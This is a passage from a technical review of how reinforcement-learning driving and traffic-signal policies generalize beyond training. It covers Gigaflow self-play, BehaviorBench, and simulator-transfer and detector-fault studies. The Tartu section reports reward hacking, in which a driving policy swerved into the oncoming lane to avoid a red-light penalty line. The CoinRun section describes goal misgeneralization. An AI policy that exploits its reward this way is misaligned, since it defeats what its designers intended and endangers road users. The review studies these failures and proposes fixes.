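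Other road users are less realistic. *DriveE2E*, AlpaSim and the version of Odyssey used in LaWanle replay the recorded traffic, and on AlpaSim the vehicles behind often run into a cautious car that slows down. HUGSIM adds scripted vehicles, some of which are programmed to steer into the test car. The replayed human drive scores 0.88 in scenarios without these vehicles and 0.15 in scenarios with them. Neither replayed nor scripted traffic can show how real drivers would respond to the policy.

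A pass rate also depends on the simulated car's controller, which turns the planned path into steering and speed. When Gao and colleagues replaced Odyssey's controller with one like AlpaSim's, their policy completed only 6 of 12 turns that it had driven cleanly before. The sample of streets is also small, since HUGSIM's 99 turns come from 22 places.

The policies performed considerably worse when moved to a different simulator. The five policies whose developers had trained or reported results on one of the simulators passed an average of 64 percent of turns there, compared with 36 percent on the other two. The simulators differ in their streets, cameras, controllers and route information, so several of these differences may have contributed to the gap. Given this gap, there is little reason to expect a pass rate from one simulator to hold on a real road.

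Like any simulator built from old recordings, a reconstruction cannot test a policy on rules or junctions that came later. Its sensors are also simulated, so KE:SAI plans tests with a research vehicle to study hardware problems such as sensor noise and poorly calibrated cameras.

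## Simulator experiments: driving policies trained by reinforcement learning

The six published models that failed most of their turns in LaWanle had not practiced in states reached through their own actions. Gigaflow, a training system from Apple, gives policies this practice. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving and no human data. Without further training, the policy scored higher than specialist policies on three driving benchmarks. Later studies found that similar policies can fail when other drivers behave differently from those in training, or when the reward leaves out something that matters on the road.

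### How Gigaflow trains a policy

Gigaflow simulates traffic as moving rectangles on a map, with no camera images. The policy observes its own motion, nearby lanes, road edges, stop lines and traffic lights, and the size, position, heading and velocity of other road users. Leaving out images keeps the cost below $5 per million kilometers, but it also means the results don't show how the policy would perform with real sensors.

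Up to 150 road users share each simulated world. They start at random places on one of eight maps, which the simulator randomly stretches, skews and mirrors, and each has to reach random destinations. Nobody scripts the scenarios. One neural network with six million parameters controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, so the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves.

If all these drivers had the same reward, the policy could come to rely on their good behavior. Gigaflow's reward combines terms for reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, staying centered in the lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. For each driver, the simulator picks random weights for these terms and gives them to the network as an input, a technique called *reward conditioning*. A driver with a low weight on red lights is likely to run them, and a few drivers go against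 the flow of traffic. The network never receives another driver's weights or destination, so it has to learn to cope with drivers who may or may not stop.

The simulator also adds noise to the policy's observations and to the vehicles' movements. This noise pushes vehicles into states they would not otherwise reach, as do the disturbed demonstrations that Zhang and colleagues recommended for cloning.

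The system trains with PPO, the policy-gradient method that Ghosh and colleagues used as their baseline. Because most driving is uneventful, it discards the samples in which the action turned out about as well as expected, which make up as much as 80 percent of the total. A full run covers more than a trillion steps, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on eight graphics processors.

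Some skills appear only after a lot of training. In one test, an obstruction forces several highway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, cars in the leftmost lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion all of them did so reliably.

### Results on three benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on CARLA routes with staged hazards and on short scenarios from nuPlan and Waymax, two simulators that start from recorded real traffic. Developers had trained or hand-designed each of the best earlier policies for a single benchmark.

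| Benchmark | How the other vehicles move | Gigaflow | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | By rules, with hazards that the tested car triggers | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | By rules, along the lane center | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | By rules, along paths that humans drove | 99.2 | 94.3 |

This is strong evidence that a frozen RL policy can cope with a large change of environment. The policy had never driven on the real street maps of nuPlan and Waymax, where its observations contained errors such as missing traffic-light states. Some nuPlan scenarios have left-hand traffic, which the mirrored training maps had probably prepared it for. The policy has no memory, so it could not adapt during a drive, and its robustness came from the variety of its training.

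Once a scenario begins, the other vehicles in nuPlan and Waymax follow versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead. The paper's description of some of these tests as taking place among human drivers is therefore only partly true. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) note in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* that the Waymax score is an aggregate that Gigaflow's developers devised, not an official measure.

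Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all of the policy's collisions in nuPlan and Waymax and concluded that it could have avoided very few. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Nine came from invalid starting positions or sensor noise, such as a vehicle appearing inside the policy's car. In four, a simulated pedestrian walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving, and in two, another driver broke a traffic-light rule. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the reviewers judged five of them to be avoidable and the policy's fault. Rule-based cars caused just over half of the 187, for example by swerving into the policy's car. In nearly all the rest, the car was already touching something, usually a pedestrian, when the scenario started. In CARLA, gridlock among the simulator's own vehicles accounted for a third of all infractions.

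The developers made these judgments themselves, although they published a video of every infraction. If the judgments are right, the policy has almost no room to improve on these benchmarks, and its scores are weak evidence of how it would handle harder traffic.

The policy also averaged 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. The test ran in Gigaflow's own simulator, with less noise than in training and with every driver's reward set to prioritize safety. It shows that copies of the policy can drive safely together. For reference, the paper mentions that US drivers travel about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the two figures are not comparable because those drivers are on real roads among other people.

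### Reproductions and camera-based students

Apple kept Gigaflow's software closed, and for more than a year no open version matched it. The car-parts supplier Valeo, KE:SAI and New York University have since released one. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that agents trained only on CARLA maps perform at or near the level of the best published policies on planning benchmarks they did not train on. Training takes one graphics processor instead of Gigaflow's eight. Anyone can now check the replication, though it is not fully independent because one of the developers, Eugene Vinitsky, also worked on Gigaflow.

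Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) object in *TerraZero* that Gigaflow's training scenes contain only copies of the policy and stationary obstacles. Their system, from the company Applied Intuition, uses no human demonstrations. It trains on real street maps as well as synthetic ones and adds rule-based road users and hazards, including jaywalkers, crashed vehicles and construction zones. Its policy ranked first on the usual nuPlan test and on interPlan, a smaller set of hand-designed scenarios that require more interaction. *SHRED* (2026) varies the traffic differently, giving cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate dynamics and rewards.

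None of these policies drives from camera images. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a two-step solution. First, an RL policy called DriveRL learns to drive from exact positions in simulated worlds that start from 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes. The other road users mostly follow rules or replay their recorded movements. DriveRL scored 94.3 on the nuPlan test where Gigaflow scored 93.8. This small lead does not show that DriveRL generalizes better, because it trained on nuPlan scenes with the same kind of rule-based traffic as the test, while Gigaflow trained with neither.

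In the second step, a camera-only network learns to copy DriveRL. DriveRL drives for 20 steps from each recorded frame, and supervised learning trains the network to plan the same path. The network never drives during training. The method resembles ordinary behavior cloning, except that the labels come from an RL policy instead of a human.

Xiaomi's engineers compared three sources of training labels on NAVSIM, the open-loop benchmark. Human paths gave a score of 93.9, DriveRL's paths to the same destinations gave 93.6, and adding DriveRL's paths to destinations the human driver had not chosen raised the score to 94.4. The RL teacher was therefore useful mainly because it could supply paths where no human path had been recorded, though these differences are small. In closed loop on HUGSIM, the camera network scored 39.4, or 46.6 with 237,000 extra simulated scenes in its training data. The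 best earlier score was 38.5.

That earlier score comes from a system in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026). This system also copies an RL teacher, but it uses DAgger, with the teacher as the expert. In the paper's own simulator, a network trained this way needed roughly 3,000 times fewer steps to pass a driving score of 60 than one that learned by RL directly from images. In both systems, RL produces the driving behavior and supervised learning transfers it to a network that can use cameras.

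### Changing the surrounding drivers

A self-play policy learns among copies of itself, so it may adapt to how they drive. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) with BehaviorBench, a benchmark that varies the other drivers. It uses 1,000 highly interactive scenarios from Waymo's recordings, including merges, blocked lanes and unprotected turns. The policy under test controls one car, and one of eight traffic models controls the other vehicles. A scenario scores zero if that car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise the score, out of 100, depends on lane keeping and comfort.

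The self-play policy in the study learned with PPO from a simple reward for reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road. Distelzweig and colleagues compared it with three alternatives. The first, SMART, is a behavior-cloned model. The second, PDM, is a rule-based planner that generates 15 candidate plans at different speeds and carries out the best one. The third is a hybrid that uses PDM but switches to the self-play policy when all of PDM's candidates would fail.

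| Surrounding traffic | Self-play policy | SMART (cloned) | PDM (rules) | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 59 | 34 | 29 | 74 |
| SMART | 47 | 37 | 30 | 63 |
| Aggressive RL drivers | 46 | 24 | 21 | 53 |
| IDM (rules) | 45 | 28 | 24 | 57 |
| Normal RL drivers | 43 | 19 | 14 | 47 |
| Mixture of the three RL styles | 43 | 15 | 13 | 45 |
| Cautious RL drivers | 40 | 10 | 8 | 39 |
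| Replayed human traffic | 37 | 38 | 21 | 52 |

The self-play policy performs best and causes the fewest collisions among its own copies, and it causes the most collisions in replayed traffic. Over 100 billion training steps, its collision rate among copies stayed near zero, while its rate among IDM cars remained about ten times higher and did not steadily improve. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane keeping, widened the gap.

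However, some kinds of traffic are simply harder. The self-play policy's score falls by 24 percent, from 59 to 45, between self-play traffic and IDM traffic. PDM's score also falls, by 18 percent, even though PDM follows fixed rules and can't overfit to training partners. The self-play policy's drop therefore overstates its overfitting, and the collision rates are better evidence of it.

The result for replayed traffic needs careful interpretation because replayed cars, as in *DriveE2E*, do not react to the tested car. If the policy turns left two seconds earlier than the human did, an oncoming car will not brake. Replay therefore favors a policy that matches the human's position at each moment, which is what cloning aims for.

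This may explain why replay is the only traffic in which SMART beats the self-play policy. SMART's lead there is also only about one point, less than the variation of about three points between training runs. In the other seven kinds of traffic, the self-play policy beats all the other baselines, including SMART among SMART's own drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they write that it holds in every kind of traffic. So the evidence shows that self-play policies perform worse among unfamiliar drivers, but not that cloned policies handle those drivers better.

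The differences were smaller on 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, which are mostly routine. The self-play policy scored 65 among copies of itself, 58 among IDM cars and 53 in replayed traffic. PDM did better than the self-play policy in four of the eight kinds of traffic, so the advantage of RL over simple rules was greatest in crowded scenes.

### Why BehaviorBench and Gigaflow disagree

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not make self-play produce general driving skill, while Gigaflow's results seem to show that it does. But the two teams trained quite different policies. All drivers in BehaviorBench's self-play training shared one fixed reward, while Gigaflow's drivers ranged from cautious to reckless. Gigaflow also trained for about ten times as many steps, with a network about ten times as large. On the nuPlan test both teams used, BehaviorBench's policy scored 67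 and Gigaflow's 94. This suggests that the results of self-play can depend heavily on how engineers set it up.

The tests were different too. PDM scores 92 on the nuPlan test, even though it can't change lanes and assumes that all other vehicles keep a constant speed, so a high score there evidently requires little negotiation with other drivers. All three of Gigaflow's benchmarks used rule-based vehicles, so they don't show how its policy would perform among replayed or learned drivers.

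Distelzweig and colleagues accept that reward conditioning produces robust policies at Gigaflow's scale. They trained their own reward-conditioned network, but in their main comparison it controls only the surrounding traffic (the aggressive, normal and cautious drivers). Testing it as the main driver in all eight kinds of traffic would help show how much of Gigaflow's robustness comes from varied rewards and how much from scale.

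### Rewards and rules that do not match the road

Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu adapted Gigaflow's method to a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put the policy in a real car. They randomized the rewards as Gigaflow does, but their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The network they studied most closely trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. It scored between 17 and 29 on three sets of CARLA routes, where Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99. The study is most useful for its close look at individual failures.

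An error in the reward caused about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed. The training simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses reward if it crosses the line. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy learned to move into that lane and drive around the line and through the junction without a penalty. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns reward in a way its designers did not intend.

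The policy was reacting to the current state here, since it observed the red light and drove around it. Sisask and colleagues suggest penalizing the policy for driving through a junction on red, which would remove this loophole. Gigaflow had very few red-light violations with an apparently similar reward, and the study does not explain the difference.

The other 84 percent of the violations occurred because the test used a different rule from training. In training, the policy lost reward only if the car touched the line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the light turns red before the car is fully inside the junction, even if the car has already crossed the line. In the terms of Wibowo and colleagues, the reward component of the environment had changed. The policy could not adjust because nothing in its observations indicated the new rule.

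A similar mismatch affected stop signs. The Tartu map does not distinguish them from yield signs, so the training reward had no penalty for failing to stop. In 62 percent of the 117 stop-sign violations the researchers watched, the policy drove on because there was no one to give way to. In 14 percent, it created a dangerous situation.

The researchers also staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of cases, even though traffic rules require the car on the side road to do so. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed the outcome only once. The policy had learned to avoid collisions without using the line, which could surprise human drivers who expect it to obey the line. It was also inconsistent at crosswalks, stopping for 39 percent of the pedestrians who were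 waiting to cross. When pedestrians were already crossing, it usually passed behind them, but in 15 percent of cases it drove in front of them.

Another result from the study supports varied training. During training, each simulated car turned and accelerated up to 10 percent more or less than the policy commanded, and the policy could not observe the difference. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA, where cars respond to commands in a more complex way, and made no meaningful progress.

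### Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

An RL policy can also fail when the reward is correct, if something else always accompanied that reward in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the policy often ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently. It had learned to go right, which in training earned the same reward as going to the coin. Placing the coin at random in a few percent of the training levels largely fixed the problem.

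This is close to the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues found in cloned policies, but practice stops a policy from relying on a cue only if the cue fails somewhere in the training environment. An RL policy that braked only when its own brake light was on would crash during training, lose reward and drop the rule. Going right in CoinRun never failed during training, so practice did not correct this.

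Self-play with a single fixed reward has the same weakness. Throughout training, other drivers behave as the policy itself would, so the policy can safely rely on this. That changes only when someone alters the traffic, as Distelzweig and colleagues did. Gigaflow's reckless drivers play a similar role to the randomly placed coins, because they behave differently often enough for the policy to learn not to rely on other drivers acting as it would.

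### Adding half an hour of human driving

Randomizing rewards makes other drivers less predictable, but it doesn't teach a policy how people actually drive. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, found that a small amount of recorded driving can help with this. They first clone a policy from about 30 minutes of human driving and freeze it. They then train a new policy by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, plus a penalty for driving differently from the clone. Training minimizes

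$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{clone}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual PPO loss, which falls as the policy earns more reward. The second measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the clone's, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The states $s$ come from the new policy's own driving, as in DAgger. In unfamiliar states the clone may favor bad actions, but the reward can outweigh the clone's influence, and the final policies drive much better than the clones they started from.

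Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies on 10,000 Waymo scenes held out from training. They compared the policies with a version of SMART that had extra closed-loop training to keep it close to the recorded drives.

| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions in replayed traffic | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with a clone | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.0% |
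| Self-play with a clone | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Self-play with a clone | 3 hours | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Self-play with a clone | 30 hours | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% |

The human data also made the driving more natural. Policies trained by pure self-play drove very fast and swerved around other cars, taking 38 time steps on average to finish a scene. With the clone, they took 64 steps, kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions. Their score on a standard measure of similarity to human driving rose from 0.68 to about 0.73, and using more than 30 minutes of human data did not raise it further. SMART scored higher, at about 0.76, but collided more often. With the clone, the remaining collisions were also less severe. The share in which the impact changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h) fell from 23 percent to 2 percent.

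With 30 minutes of data, the policies were slightly worse at staying on the road in replayed traffic, and the rate of leaving it rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. The 30 minutes include only the demonstrations. The street layouts, starting positions and goals for self-play also came from Waymo's recordings. On the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, the policies still caused collisions in 2 to 3 percent of cases.

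The replay test may exaggerate the improvement in safety, because a policy that travels at a human pace fits better into recorded traffic even if it is no better at reacting to other drivers. But collisions among copies of the policy also became rarer, which a better fit with recorded traffic can't explain. The policies that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly in replayed traffic caused collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of replay tests but in about 1 percent of tests among copies, so they too had adapted to the drivers they trained with. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that replayed and rule-based cars are only substitutes for people, and that their tests don't show how the policies would do on real roads.

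## Simulator experiments: traffic signals when demand changes

Many junctions already have signal controllers that respond to live traffic without any training, so traffic signal experiments can separate the effect of reacting to current conditions from the effect of learning. If RL copes with change only because it observes the current state, these controllers should cope just as well. In simulation they sometimes do better than RL, particularly when the RL policy was trained on a single traffic pattern.

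### Three ways to control a junction

A *fixed-time* controller follows a timetable that engineers compute from past traffic counts, often with separate plans for different hours and days. Suppose a junction repeats a 90-second cycle with 80 seconds of green, and each lane releases one car every two seconds of green. If past counts show 900 cars an hour from the north and 300 from the east, the engineers might give the north 60 seconds and the east 20, which is enough for 1,200 and 400 cars an hour. If demand then reverses, the east still gets 20 seconds, and its queue grows by 500 cars an hour.

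An *actuated* controller applies hand-written rules to live detector readings. It typically keeps a light green while cars keep arriving, within a minimum and a maximum time. After the reversal, it would shorten the north's green and extend the east's. It does this without learning, but engineers usually choose its time limits with past traffic in mind, so the limits can go out of date too. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, point out that when demand far exceeds capacity, most greens run to their maximum and the controller behaves much like a fixed plan. Established adaptive systems such as SCATS and SCOOT go further and keep recalculating the timings from detector data.

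In an RL controller, a policy trained in simulation makes the choice. The policy that Kwesiga and colleagues trained receives the number of vehicles in each lane and how long the current lights have been green. It picks which two compatible *movements* (streams of traffic such as the eastbound left turn) get the next green. Its reward falls as total delay rises. After training, the policy is frozen, so it reacts to traffic in the same sense as the actuated controller does.

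RL can learn to anticipate arrivals, because training takes into account what usually happens after each choice. Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, explain why this can fail when demand changes. Suppose six cars are waiting on each road. In morning traffic most new arrivals come from the north, so the policy learns to give the north the green. In the evening most come from the east, so the east should get the green, even though the detector readings are identical. This is posterior drift, as in the earlier example of the speed limit that the cameras could not see.

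### Measuring how far demand has moved

To study this systematically, researchers need a number for how different two traffic patterns are. Taschin and Tonguz (2025), in *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, adapt a statistic called GEH, which traffic engineers use to compare hourly flows. They divide an hour into five-minute intervals and count the vehicles making each movement. If one pattern has $a$ vehicles in an interval and the other has $b$, the interval counts as different when

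$$\sqrt{\frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}} > 5$$

The distance between the patterns is the total number of such intervals across all movements. With 12 movements and 12 intervals, it can range from 0 to 144.

Taschin and Tonguz generated 20 patterns for one simulated junction, each with 4,000 vehicles in an hour but a different mix of movements. The average interval therefore has about 28 vehicles for each movement. The formula counts an interval with 28 vehicles in one pattern as different only if the other pattern has at least 80, or fewer than two. The measure doesn't record how far an interval is past the threshold.

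Taschin and Tonguz calibrated an actuated controller and trained an RL controller for each of the 20 patterns, then tested every controller on every pattern, for 400 tests of each type. As the distance between the training and test patterns grew, travel time rose and throughput (the number of vehicles that got through the junction) fell for both types. The link between distance and travel time was generally stronger for RL. They suggest that RL degrades more sharply because it fits its training pattern more closely, while the actuated rules suit a broad range of traffic.

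That explanation is plausible, but the statistics they compare measure how closely travel time follows distance, not how steeply it rises. A controller's travel time could rise only slightly with distance and still follow it closely. Some demand patterns are also harder for any controller. If the most lopsided patterns are both far from the others and hard to serve, travel time will rise with distance even for a controller that adapts perfectly.

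In an earlier study of a junction in Orem, Utah, an RL policy performed much worse when demand changed, though the study had no actuated controller for comparison. Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, trained the policy on simulated traffic based on real counts from 7 to 8 a.m. In that hour, 98 percent of vehicles got through, with an average travel time of 74 seconds. On traffic from 5 to 6 p.m. the same day, 66 percent got through, and the average travel time was 635 seconds, including time spent waiting to enter the simulated road.

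The evening hour differed in volume and mix of movements, so Tonguz and Taschin varied the two separately. With the morning mix held constant, the policy did best at about 4,000 vehicles an hour, close to its training volume, and worse with either more or less traffic. Lighter traffic should be easier for any competent controller, so the worse performance there is good evidence that the policy itself had become unsuitable. In a larger set of 91 combinations of volume and mix, travel time rose by an average of 42 percent for each small step in the mix, and by 76 percent for each extra 500 vehicles an hour. The first step in the mix changed the shares of the eight movements by 12 percentage points in total.

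Part of the problem may be that the policy received vehicle counts only within 30 meters of the junction, which is room for about four cars per lane. Queues of five and fifty cars therefore produced nearly the same counts.

One option is to retrain the policy for each new traffic pattern, which took about two hours in tests by Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues. MetaLight, a method that prepares a policy in advance for quick relearning, took about two minutes. On five artificial patterns, its travel times were 4 to 22 percent longer than those of policies trained for each pattern, while those of an unadapted policy were up to 66 percent longer. The ranking was less consistent on real traffic counts. In one test on an evening peak, the unadapted policy averaged 85 seconds and MetaLight 90.

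### Training on more than one pattern

Kwesiga and colleagues compared RL with a demanding version of actuated control. They re-optimized the actuated timings for every test pattern with Synchro, a standard signal-timing program, but left the RL policies unchanged. The researchers trained one policy only on traffic pattern A and the other on patterns A, B and C. They used patterns D, E and F only for testing. The patterns differed in traffic volume and in where vehicles came from and went, and all of them loaded the junction to between about half its capacity and slightly over capacity.

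On pattern A, both policies reduced the average delay on each of the eight movements by 11 to 32 percent. Training on three patterns took more than twice as long to level off, but the resulting policy performed almost as well on A. The two policies' performance differed more on the held-out patterns. In the table, a difference of 0 means the patterns are identical, and larger numbers (up to 1) mean they are less similar.

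| Test pattern | Difference from A | Difference from the nearest of A, B and C | Policy trained on A | Policy trained on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | Less delay than actuated control on most movements | About the same as the policy trained on A |
| F | 0.455 | 0.347 | Uneven | Clearly better than the policy trained on A on the busiest movements |
| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | More delay than actuated control on eastbound traffic | Less delay than actuated control on most movements |

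On pattern D, hand-written rules with suitable settings beat a narrowly trained RL policy on an important part of the traffic. The more broadly trained policy beat the same rules, even though nobody had adjusted it for D. It did slightly worse than the rules on two left turns with 60 vehicles an hour each, probably because these turns add little to the total delay that its reward measures.

Adding B and C to the training cut the distance between D and the nearest training pattern from 0.603 to 0.349, so the second policy had less far to generalize. Nobody tested it on a pattern as far from all its training data as D is from A. The table therefore seems to support a weaker claim than the one Kwesiga and colleagues make, that the policy is robust to highly dissimilar demand.

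A narrowly trained policy may not respond to the live counts it receives, like the commuting policy trained only on days when road A was faster. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* that if traffic always builds up the same way, a rule such as "switch after 15 seconds" can earn nearly as much reward as responding to the queues. An RL policy that learns such a rule behaves like a fixed plan.

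Their remedy is to start every training run with different proportions of cars turning left, turning right and going straight. They tested it on a simulated road in Taoyuan, Taiwan, with five junctions in a row. They trained all the policies on a peak hour with about 4,800 vehicles, then tested them on a late-evening hour with about 1,800. The comparison included a fixed plan and MaxPressure, a hand-written rule that gives the green light to the movements with the largest difference between the queue before the junction and the queue after it.

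In the evening hour, average travel time was 129 seconds with the fixed plan and 127 with MaxPressure. The three policies trained with constant turning proportions averaged 130 to 136 seconds, slower than the fixed plan, although they had been faster in the peak hour. Among the policies trained with varied proportions, the one that observed the whole road averaged 119 seconds, the one that observed neighboring junctions averaged 124, and the one that observed only its own junction averaged 129, about the same as the fixed plan. The differences are small in light traffic, but varied training also shortened travel times in the peak hour for all three types of policy.

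*Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) reports more favorable results for a junction in Kuwait, using real hourly counts. The signals turn green in a fixed order, and the policy chooses how long each green lasts, from 15 to 60 seconds. It was trained on weekday traffic and was not updated during any of the tests below. The table gives the average delay in seconds per vehicle.

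| Traffic in the test | Fixed plan | Queue-based rule | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, as in training | 50.7 | 41.5 | 27.2 |
| 15 percent less | 43.3 | 35.8 | 26.3 |
| 15 percent more | 52.1 | 46.8 | 29.4 |
| Friday (weekend) | 44.5 | 34.7 | 25.9 |
| Saturday (weekend) | 48.6 | 40.2 | 26.6 |

These results support the claim that a frozen RL policy can handle moderate changes, but the weekend test was relatively easy because traffic was lighter, and delays fell under all three controllers. Alsaqabi also did not train a policy on weekend traffic, so the results do not show how much better such a policy would have performed than the weekday policy.

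The lead over actuated control is less certain. Alsaqabi's "actuated" rule bases the length of the green light on the number of stopped cars, reaching the full 60 seconds at 50 cars. An ordinary actuated controller would end the green once cars stopped arriving, so it might have done better. The five random seeds gave almost identical results, but they varied only the simulated traffic in the tests, so they don't show whether a newly trained policy would do as well.

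The results also depended heavily on the reward. When Alsaqabi removed the penalties for queues and waiting, leaving only a reward for each vehicle that got through, the average delay rose to 77 seconds, compared with 49 for the fixed plan across the same three weekday volumes. Tonguz and Taschin used this simpler kind of reward in Utah, which may have contributed to their policy's poor results outside its training hour.

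### Faulty detectors, late signals and different goals

In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) kept demand the same and changed other parts of the problem one at a time. They trained policies in one traffic simulator and tested them in another, which stood in for the real world. Before making any changes, they adjusted the simulators until travel times matched to within 20 seconds. They used ten road networks from five cities, with 1 to 16 junctions each, and tried 18 remedies.

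Some experiments simulated detector faults. Such faults are realistic, since a quarter of 2,263 freeway detectors reported no data in a seven-month field study that Al Rafi and colleagues cite. The table shows average travel times in seconds for three cases. "Varied training" means that the policy trained with a new random mixture of detector faults in every run.

| Network and fault | RL, no fault | RL with the fault | RL with the fault, varied training | MaxPressure with the fault | Fixed plan |
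|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City, one junction, very noisy counts | 127 | 1,448 | 135 | 130 | 183 |
| Cologne, one junction, very noisy counts | 55 | 59 | 58 | 90 | 114 |
| Cologne, three junctions, each detector has a 5 percent chance of failing | 71 | 144 | 201 | 1,257 | 169 |

In Bullhead City the noise made RL almost eight times slower than a timetable that uses no detectors, while MaxPressure coped well. In the third case MaxPressure collapsed. A failed detector reports zero cars, so the rule can leave a real queue waiting indefinitely. A rule that reacts to current traffic is therefore only as reliable as its measurements of that traffic, whether engineers wrote the rule or RL produced it. Each RL result comes from a single training run, and the failure results also depend on which detectors failed, so the exact numbers matter less than the reversal between the two methods.

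Delayed actions hurt performance most overall. Many real signals show a countdown before they change, so Al Rafi and colleagues made each decision take effect 20 to 60 seconds late. By then, the queues that prompted the decision have changed. Two remedies that predict the traffic at the moment of the switch recovered most of the lost performance, even though they assumed a 20-second delay when the real one was up to 60 seconds. Training a policy with the delay but letting it act on current readings recovered much less.

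Real signal programs also forbid some switches between green phases, such as those that would break a required order. These restrictions usually did less harm, and the fixes worked fairly reliably. The best results came from training under many random sets of rules and then replacing any forbidden choice with the policy's next-best legal one.

The other changes were harder to deal with. For faulty detectors, the best remedy on average was a neural network that estimates the true readings from the corrupted ones. For vehicles that accelerate and brake differently, as in rain or snow, training on a range of vehicle behavior worked about as well as estimating the new behavior. None of these remedies helped on every road network. On the least congested one, little performance had been lost, and several remedies did more harm than the original fault.

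The test of changed goals scored policies on a hidden mixture of objectives such as emissions, safety and fairness. Only one of three remedies did better than keeping the original policy. It estimated the weights of the hidden objectives from trial runs, then retrained the policy. It had a built-in advantage because it could keep the original policy if retraining didn't help.

The goals were difficult to define. The first version of the fairness score compared how many vehicles from each approach had got through the junction, so a gridlocked junction scored better than a fair one because every approach was equally stuck. Al Rafi and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting time.

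### Traffic that responds to the signals

The simulated junctions are simpler than real ones. Sim2Signal has no pedestrians. Kwesiga and colleagues modeled a junction without right turns and used the simulator's default driver behavior. In the Kuwait study, all vehicles are identical cars whose drivers obey the lights. Alsaqabi also warns that a junction that clears its queues faster may move them to the next junction, which a model of a single junction can't show.

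A more basic problem is that the simulated drivers do not change their routes in response to the signals. The engineers set the demand in advance, so a better controller serves the same cars with less delay. On a real street, a shorter wait for the eastbound left turn would attract some drivers from parallel roads, and the added demand would cancel part of the time saved. The controller would also face a mix of traffic that was not in its training counts. Engineers could retrain it on new counts, but those would describe the traffic that the current signals had attracted, which might shift again after retraining.

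The controller itself causes this change in its environment, just as a car that always yields leads other drivers to learn to cut in front of it. The change would also affect fixed and actuated control, so it is unclear which type of controller would lose more performance. In real-traffic experiments, such as the highway trial with RL-controlled cars, other drivers can at least respond.

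## Experiments that separate the data from the training objective

The self-play policy in BehaviorBench beat the cloned one in most kinds of traffic, and neither policy kept learning once it was in use. The two differed in both their data and their training objective, so the comparison doesn't show whether the reward or the practice through self-play made the difference. To separate the effects of data and objective, researchers have trained policies with different objectives on the same log, fine-tuned the same language model in different ways, and applied the same supervised loss to different data.

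### The same log with and without rewards

Behavior cloning and offline RL can both learn from a fixed log, so comparing them shows what the recorded rewards add. In the earlier example of two drivers with opposite strengths, suppose the log holds a score for each half of the drive. Ann gets 5 points for taking the bend smoothly and 1 for braking late for the light. Ben gets 1 point for cutting the bend and 5 for stopping gently at the light. Both drives total 6, and both cars pass through the same state between the bend and the light.

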